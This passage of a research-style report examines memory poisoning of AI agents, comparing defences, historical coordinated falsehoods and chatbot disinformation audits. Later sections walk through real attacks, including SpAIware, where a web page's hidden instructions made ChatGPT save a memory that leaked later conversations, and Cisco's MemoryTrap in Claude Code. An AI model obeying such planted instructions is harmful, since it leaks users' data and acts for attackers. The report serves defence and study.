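Karunanidhi proposes replacing the score penalty with a limit on how many retrieval slots untrusted memories may fill. A very similar planted note could then take no more than its share, and honest outside evidence would still have some slots. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

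A limit of three would have changed nothing in the experiment, because three planted memories among 15 were enough to cut accuracy to 30%. A limit of one would stop the agent from seeing several planted memories that agree. But the planted memories resembled the question more closely than the genuine evidence did, so one of them would probably take the only place, and the agent would then still not see a genuine notice from outside.

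A separate limit for each channel might work better. Only one of the five March notes could then fill the mailbox's one place, and a letter from the supplier through another channel would have its own. The company would again have to stop the adversary from opening new channels. The agent would still have to decide between A and B, but it would at least see that both had support.

### Patterns in who wrote what, and when

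Untrusted labels treat all outsiders alike. MemShield, the system from Deshmukh and colleagues described earlier, instead scores the metadata of the retrieved records with three measures:

- Burst is the share of pairs that arrived within a set time of each other.
- Writer overlap is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records.
- Context overlap is the largest share of records that came from one context, such as a single session.

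In MemShield's example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. Three of the four retrieved records answer yes, and one writer stored all three in one session within four seconds. The fourth record is a genuine definition. Three of the six pairs of records arrived together, so burst is 0.5. Two writers produced the four records, so writer overlap is 0.5. Context overlap is 0.75. A trained formula combines these values into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the set without reading the records or calling a language model.

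If the score is below the threshold, a language model examines each record. Deshmukh and colleagues set its sensitivity using 30 clean sets, so that the chance of a false alarm from this step is at most 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%. In their abstract, they say the whole system stays within this limit, but in their slides they report false alarms on 9.6% of clean sets. The limit covers only the language model step, and the metadata test adds more false alarms.

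The language model contributed little to detection, since the metadata test alone caught the same share of coordinated attacks as the whole system. The result therefore depends less on the four fairly small models used in the experiments, but detection relies mostly on metadata the attacker may be able to influence.

Two of the evasions that lowered detection, spreading records over time and changing writers, might be easy in the supplier case. Deshmukh and colleagues tested time windows from 15 minutes to six hours, so notes that arrive a day apart would not count as a burst. Changing writers would be easy if the system treated each sender's address as a separate writer, but not if it treated the whole mailbox as one writer.

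A single planted record leaves no pattern to find, and Deshmukh and colleagues exclude this case. MemShield therefore complements MemPoison's write-time check, which did best against single false records.

### Costs when nothing is attacking

Most of an agent's memories are harmless, so a defence's false alarms may do more damage than its attack results suggest. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, September 2026) measured this damage for four simple defences, using 750 turns of ordinary conversation and 255 questions. Each test ran three times, and the agent and the defences all used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

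A filter for injection phrases never blocked anything. A language model that screened new turns blocked 9 of 2,250, the same three in each run. In another check, the model judged whether to trust each memory as the agent retrieved it, and 2.2% of the memories judged were dropped. None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points. Screening new turns added 1.5% to the agent's token use, and the check at retrieval added 3.0%.

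Accuracy did not reflect all of the damage. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so with a 2.2% error rate, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer who didn't know the outcomes examined 50 of the dropped memories, and the author settled four unclear cases. Only two drops had any justification in the memory's content. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, though only three of these turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model judged each memory without seeing the question or the memory's source conversation, which may explain many of the mistakes.

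Bhowmik also tested a provenance check on a dataset that doesn't record where turns came from. The check therefore treated every turn as the user's and blocked none. It caused no harm in this test, but that isn't evidence that provenance checks are harmless in general.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured that drawback in November. Six current models worked as a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for invented companies. In each run, 15 true details arrived only in outside documents, and in the attack tests 30 planted items arrived the same way. One version of the defence showed the agent a label saying whether each memory was trusted. In the other, a program outside the model also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't lead to a payment or a message until the user confirmed it. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted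 value in ten.

The table shows attack success. It also shows the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, measured in separate runs without an attacker.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
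| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

With enforcement, every model completed 86% of the 105 requests without consulting the user. The rest required one exchange with the user for each of the 15 outside details. After that exchange, the agent kept the detail as something the user had told it, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of outside details the agent relies on, not with how often it uses them.

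The cautious models asked the user more questions when labels were not enforced, because the memory could merge trusted and untrusted records. When it merged the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the combined record became untrusted, and the agent later asked the same question again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the user repeated an earlier question. An adversary could exploit this by sending notes about every supplier, which would make the agent distrust what the user had already confirmed. The enforced version prevents this by never merging trusted and untrusted records.

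Some models had low attack rates partly because they saved little from outside documents, even when the information was genuine. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved few of the planted items, but it also saved only three of eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in such documents. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight.

The planted texts were simple templates, so the results without enforcement probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. Enforcement doesn't depend on how the texts are worded, but it relies on the user to reject planted values. When the simulated user approved half of them, attack success with Llama rose to 15%.

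### When the supplier really has moved

Now suppose the supplier has changed to account B and says so in one honest email. The defences differ in what they let the agent learn from that email and in how much protection the company loses by allowing this.

With a small weight on trust, the agent can act on the email immediately, but it could act on a forged email just as quickly. With the large weight, it may never see the email and will go on paying the old account. MemShield's metadata test would let through a single email, honest or forged, and would flag emails only if several arrived together. An agent using this test could therefore learn from a stranger who writes once, but it would have little protection against a single forged email.

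PoEM can force the agent to confirm the new account before paying, though it doesn't assess whether the email is true. Enforced labels have much the same effect. The agent remembers the email and asks about it when a payment is due, so a truthful email from a stranger leads to only one extra question. Discarding outside records altogether interferes much more with legitimate work. Motwani cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut the share of legitimate actions that went ahead from 93% to 53%.

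Asking the user protects the company only if the user checks the answer through another channel. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right account. A real user might open the same mailbox, find the forged supplier notice and give the agent the number in it. The agent would then store the forger's account as information from the user.

*PerMIT* proposes sharing approvals among users so that each user has to answer fewer of these questions. In a simulated community of 120 people, sharing saved each person an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. The shared knowledge also raised average scores on telecom support tasks that the agents had not seen before, by 14 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 points with Kimi K2.5, but it made no clear difference with GLM-5.

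In the simulations, a community also became less safe when its reviewers made the same mistakes. This might happen if the forger sent the March notes to all of the supplier's customers.

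## Coherent falsehoods in real records and deployed agents

Groups of people who check records have accepted coherent falsehoods for years at a time. One person wrote many Chinese Wikipedia articles about an invented history of medieval Russia, and German intelligence spent much of the Second World War reading reports from spies who did not exist. In both cases, the records agreed because a single author or office had written them.

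### The silver mine at Kashin

Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how an editor who called herself Zhemao invented a great silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town. Chinese Wikipedia used to describe the mine as one of the largest in the world. In the false account, some 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked there, and Moscow and Tver fought over it in a series of wars between 1305 and 1485.

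Zhemao began in 2010 with false stories about a real Chinese official and turned to Russian history two years later. She created 206 articles and added to hundreds more, writing several million words in all. She mixed real people and rivalries with invented ones, so many of the details a reader could easily check were true. She also ran a small Sybil attack, using at least four accounts that made one another look credible.

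In her apology, Zhemao explained that she had written most of the false entries to fill gaps left by the earliest ones. A mine that size would have had owners, engineers and wars connected to it, and each new article made the earlier ones look better supported. To meet BonJour's strict conditions for coherence, she would have had to do the same extra work, which she was willing to do.

Wikipedia's editors usually check that an article cites proper sources, but they seldom open an obscure source to see whether it supports the text. In 2022, a novelist called Yifan checked one while reading Chinese Wikipedia articles on Russian history for ideas. He had noticed that the Russian versions were shorter or didn't exist, which was odd for such an important subject. He then found that a footnote about medieval mining methods cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

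Yifan compared the articles with Russian Wikipedia, which Zhemao hadn't written, and traced a claim back to its supposed source. Neither clue was a contradiction within Chinese Wikipedia. The Russian edition wasn't a true anchor, since anyone can edit it, and a hoaxer who wrote good Russian could have planted matching articles there.

By 17 June, editors had deleted most of the invented articles and reversed Zhemao's changes to others. They warned that some affected entries might remain and that the false claims might have spread to other sites, where they could look like independent confirmation. Sixth Tone at first reported that the real town of Kashin was fictional too, and corrected this after reading a Russian news site.

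### Garbo's 27 sub-agents

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo, persuaded German intelligence in 1941 to send him to London as a spy. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports about Britain using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines. One report mentioned men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine". This would have made anyone who knew Glasgow suspicious, but his German readers apparently didn't know the city.

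Pujol reached London in April 1942 and began working with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 they had invented 27 sub-agents, each with a life story, and written 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. They also sent true information too late to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Pujol posted a report that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 timed the letter to arrive too late, but the postmark showed that he had sent it before the landings. His German controllers replied that his last reports were "magnificent". Accurate reports like this one increased the Germans' trust in him, just as they would increase the trust given to a source in Hunter and Tadey's system.

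In 1944 this trust helped the Allies hide the purpose of the Normandy landings. Garbo's network and other double agents sent small pieces of evidence for an imaginary army of 150,000 men in south-east England, ready to attack the Pas de Calais. Three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August. The story also fitted Hitler's existing belief that the invasion would come there, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to Garbo alone.

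If German intelligence had recorded where each report came from, most of the sub-agents' reports would have traced back to Garbo and counted as one source. That would have helped, but not enough, because MI5 also wrote letters that seemed to come by a separate route. These were from the sub-agent known as Agent 3, who had his own secret ink and wrote to his own cover address in Lisbon. From January 1941 a British committee coordinated the false information from all the double agents. Its chairman, J. C. Masterman, whom MI5 quotes, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". If he was right, the fault bound f was as large as the number of German agents in Britain, and no way of counting those agents would have worked.

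Garbo's output also discouraged the Germans from looking for better evidence. MI5 cites the official history of British intelligence, which concludes that the Germans, at least in Spain, received so much from his network that they stopped trying to get other spies into Britain. An agent that consults the registry only when it is uncertain would have a similar weakness, because it could skip the lookup after reading five notes that agree.

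The attack on Calais that Garbo had predicted never came, but this did not expose him. On 29 July 1944 the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. He went into hiding that September after a scare that he was about to be exposed, while his network kept sending false reports. Nothing in MI5's account suggests that the Germans ever found out. Pujol published his story in 1985, and MI5 released its files in 1999.

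### The Pravda network

Chatbots that search the web have encountered a much larger set of records with a common origin. In February 2024 the French government agency Viginum exposed what is now usually called the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to a summary in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model trained without the network's content. Danshyna, in *Don’t ask ChatGPT*, reports Viginum's finding that one IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers the sites.

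The claims also spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that users add to posts on X. A chatbot could therefore find the same claim on a Pravda site, on Wikipedia and in a Community Note, and treat these as three independent sources.

A chatbot retrieves web pages in much the same way that an agent retrieves memories, and an agent with memory may save what it reads. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains NewsGuard's argument that the sites were meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. An American nonprofit had reached a similar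 conclusion a month earlier, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this interpretation. In April 2025 its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 came from NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 from questions the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. The three questions on widely debunked claims seem to have produced none. The researchers blame data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

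But data voids and deliberate manipulation can combine. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, and an adversary can invent an event that no honest reporter has reason to cover.

### Why the audits disagree

Later audits have produced even more varied figures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found in October 2025 that questions about peace talks led to twice as many citations of Russian state sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. Ridl gives ISD's overall figure as 18% of answers, counting both pro-Kremlin narratives and links to relevant sources. In July 2026 the think tank Demos examined claims from a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without giving their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

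The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), an audit that tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. But the audit counted a claim as repeated even if the model added a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and presented 28% as true, while Mistral flagged or contradicted 20% and presented 48% as true. So about 20% of Claude's 128 answers and 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true.

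Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe the largest study so far, published in December. They generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when they asked about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers aligned with those narratives, and the share was lower for ordinary questions.

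| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims | Not given here | 33% repeated a claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested April 2025 | Pravda network claims, mostly obscure | 416 | 5% supported a claim |
| ISD, October 2025 | War in Ukraine | Not given here | 18% contained pro-Kremlin narratives or links |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
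| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated a claim, often with a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with propaganda narratives |

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because their samples were too small. Small samples make results less precise, but the error can go in either direction, and the April 2025 study was also small and found only 5%. Differences in the questions and in what counted as repeating a claim probably explain more of the disagreement. The models also changed between audits. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a 30-question test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in August. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while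 the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Greene and Shapiro's low figure is the better guide for someone who asks a chatbot about the war, but the results on data voids are more relevant to an agent with an adversary. The adversary can choose a topic that very few sources cover, such as a small supplier's bank account.

GDI's audit also includes a good example of how to handle records that agree. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that all the reports it had found came from state media citing a single source, the Russian Defence Ministry. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to presenting it as settled fact.

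Blocking known bad sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the claims may have reached Claude through other sites.

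### Demonstrations on deployed assistants

Security researchers have shown that outsiders can write to the memory of commercial assistants. The best-known case is SpAIware, which Johann Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained hidden instructions.
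2. ChatGPT followed them and saved a new memory, which contained an instruction to load an image from the attacker's server.
3. In every later chat, ChatGPT loaded the image and put the conversation into its web address, so the server received whatever the user and ChatGPT wrote. The image could be invisible.

Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories in ChatGPT, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. He demonstrated the theft of conversations in June, and in September OpenAI fixed it in the macOS app by stopping ChatGPT from sending data out through images. According to Rehberger, a web page could still store any memory, so the fix would not have kept a false bank account out of ChatGPT's memory.

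In an earlier demonstration, Rehberger planted several false memories at once. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* lists them: the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. These claims don't support one another, and a check against the user's real age would have caught at least the first.

Two security companies have since published similar attacks on ChatGPT. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including one that persists between chats. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file plants an instruction in memory, and ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question.

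Researchers at Cisco found a comparable problem, which they called MemoryTrap, in Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) explains that a developer copied a software project, and Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the developer agreed, a malicious package could write to the assistant's memory and settings and influence its work on other projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, the instructions that the model treats as most authoritative. Fewer planted memories could then override other instructions, but an attacker might still want to change the memory files.

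The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included memory poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 with contributions from over 100 people. Entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", covers attacker-controlled content that an agent keeps and continues to trust. The listing shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

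### Attempts on real users

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools made such buttons easy to add to a website.

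Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported problems in its own assistant, Copilot. But these were real attempts on ordinary users, unlike SpAIware and MemoryTrap.

The method is also a problem for defences that label records by channel, because the company wrote the prompt but it reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Louck's monitor and *PerMIT* both give the user's words special authority, so a company using either defence would have to treat text from a link as coming from outside. A memory that calls a website trustworthy could also affect how the assistant treats everything it later reads there. Microsoft points out that this might include comments left by strangers.

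OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes Microsoft's finding about the 50 prompts but wrongly says that over 50 companies were involved. A reader who found both pages might mistake them for two independent sources.

### Falsehoods that nobody has found

Zhemao's articles show that a large set of false records can survive for ten years in front of many readers, and Garbo's reports show that a well-resourced organisation can still trust a source after its main prediction has failed. We can't tell from such cases how often this happens, because we learn of a falsehood only after somebody exposes it or its author confesses.

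This matters especially for coherent clusters, which are designed to avoid discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers plant 1,000 lone falsehoods and 100 coherent clusters. If investigators find half of the lone falsehoods and 2% of the clusters, they will know of 500 lone falsehoods and two clusters. Clusters will seem to make up 0.4% of attacks when they actually make up about 9%. The known cases will also make such falsehoods seem shorter-lived than they are, because the most durable ones are still undiscovered.

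This problem applies less to Garbo's case because his own side revealed it, but governments are more likely to publicise their successes than their failures. Chatbot auditors can measure a rate because they choose the questions, but they have to start with claims that somebody has already identified as false or doubtful.

No public report appears to describe an attacker planting a coherent cluster in the memory of a deployed agent. Three cases come close. The Pravda sites support one another, but chatbots found them on the web, not in their own memories. The false memories that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT were unrelated to one another. Some of the prompts Microsoft found contained a whole advertisement with several claims that agreed, but each prompt was a single record.

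Attackers may not have needed clusters so far, since one record was enough in every demonstration on a commercial assistant. That could change if more assistants begin to compare their memories before acting. Clusters may also already exist, and nobody has looked for them in the right way. Microsoft advises companies to search for links containing words such as "remember", "trusted source" and "in future conversations", but the five March notes need not contain any of these.
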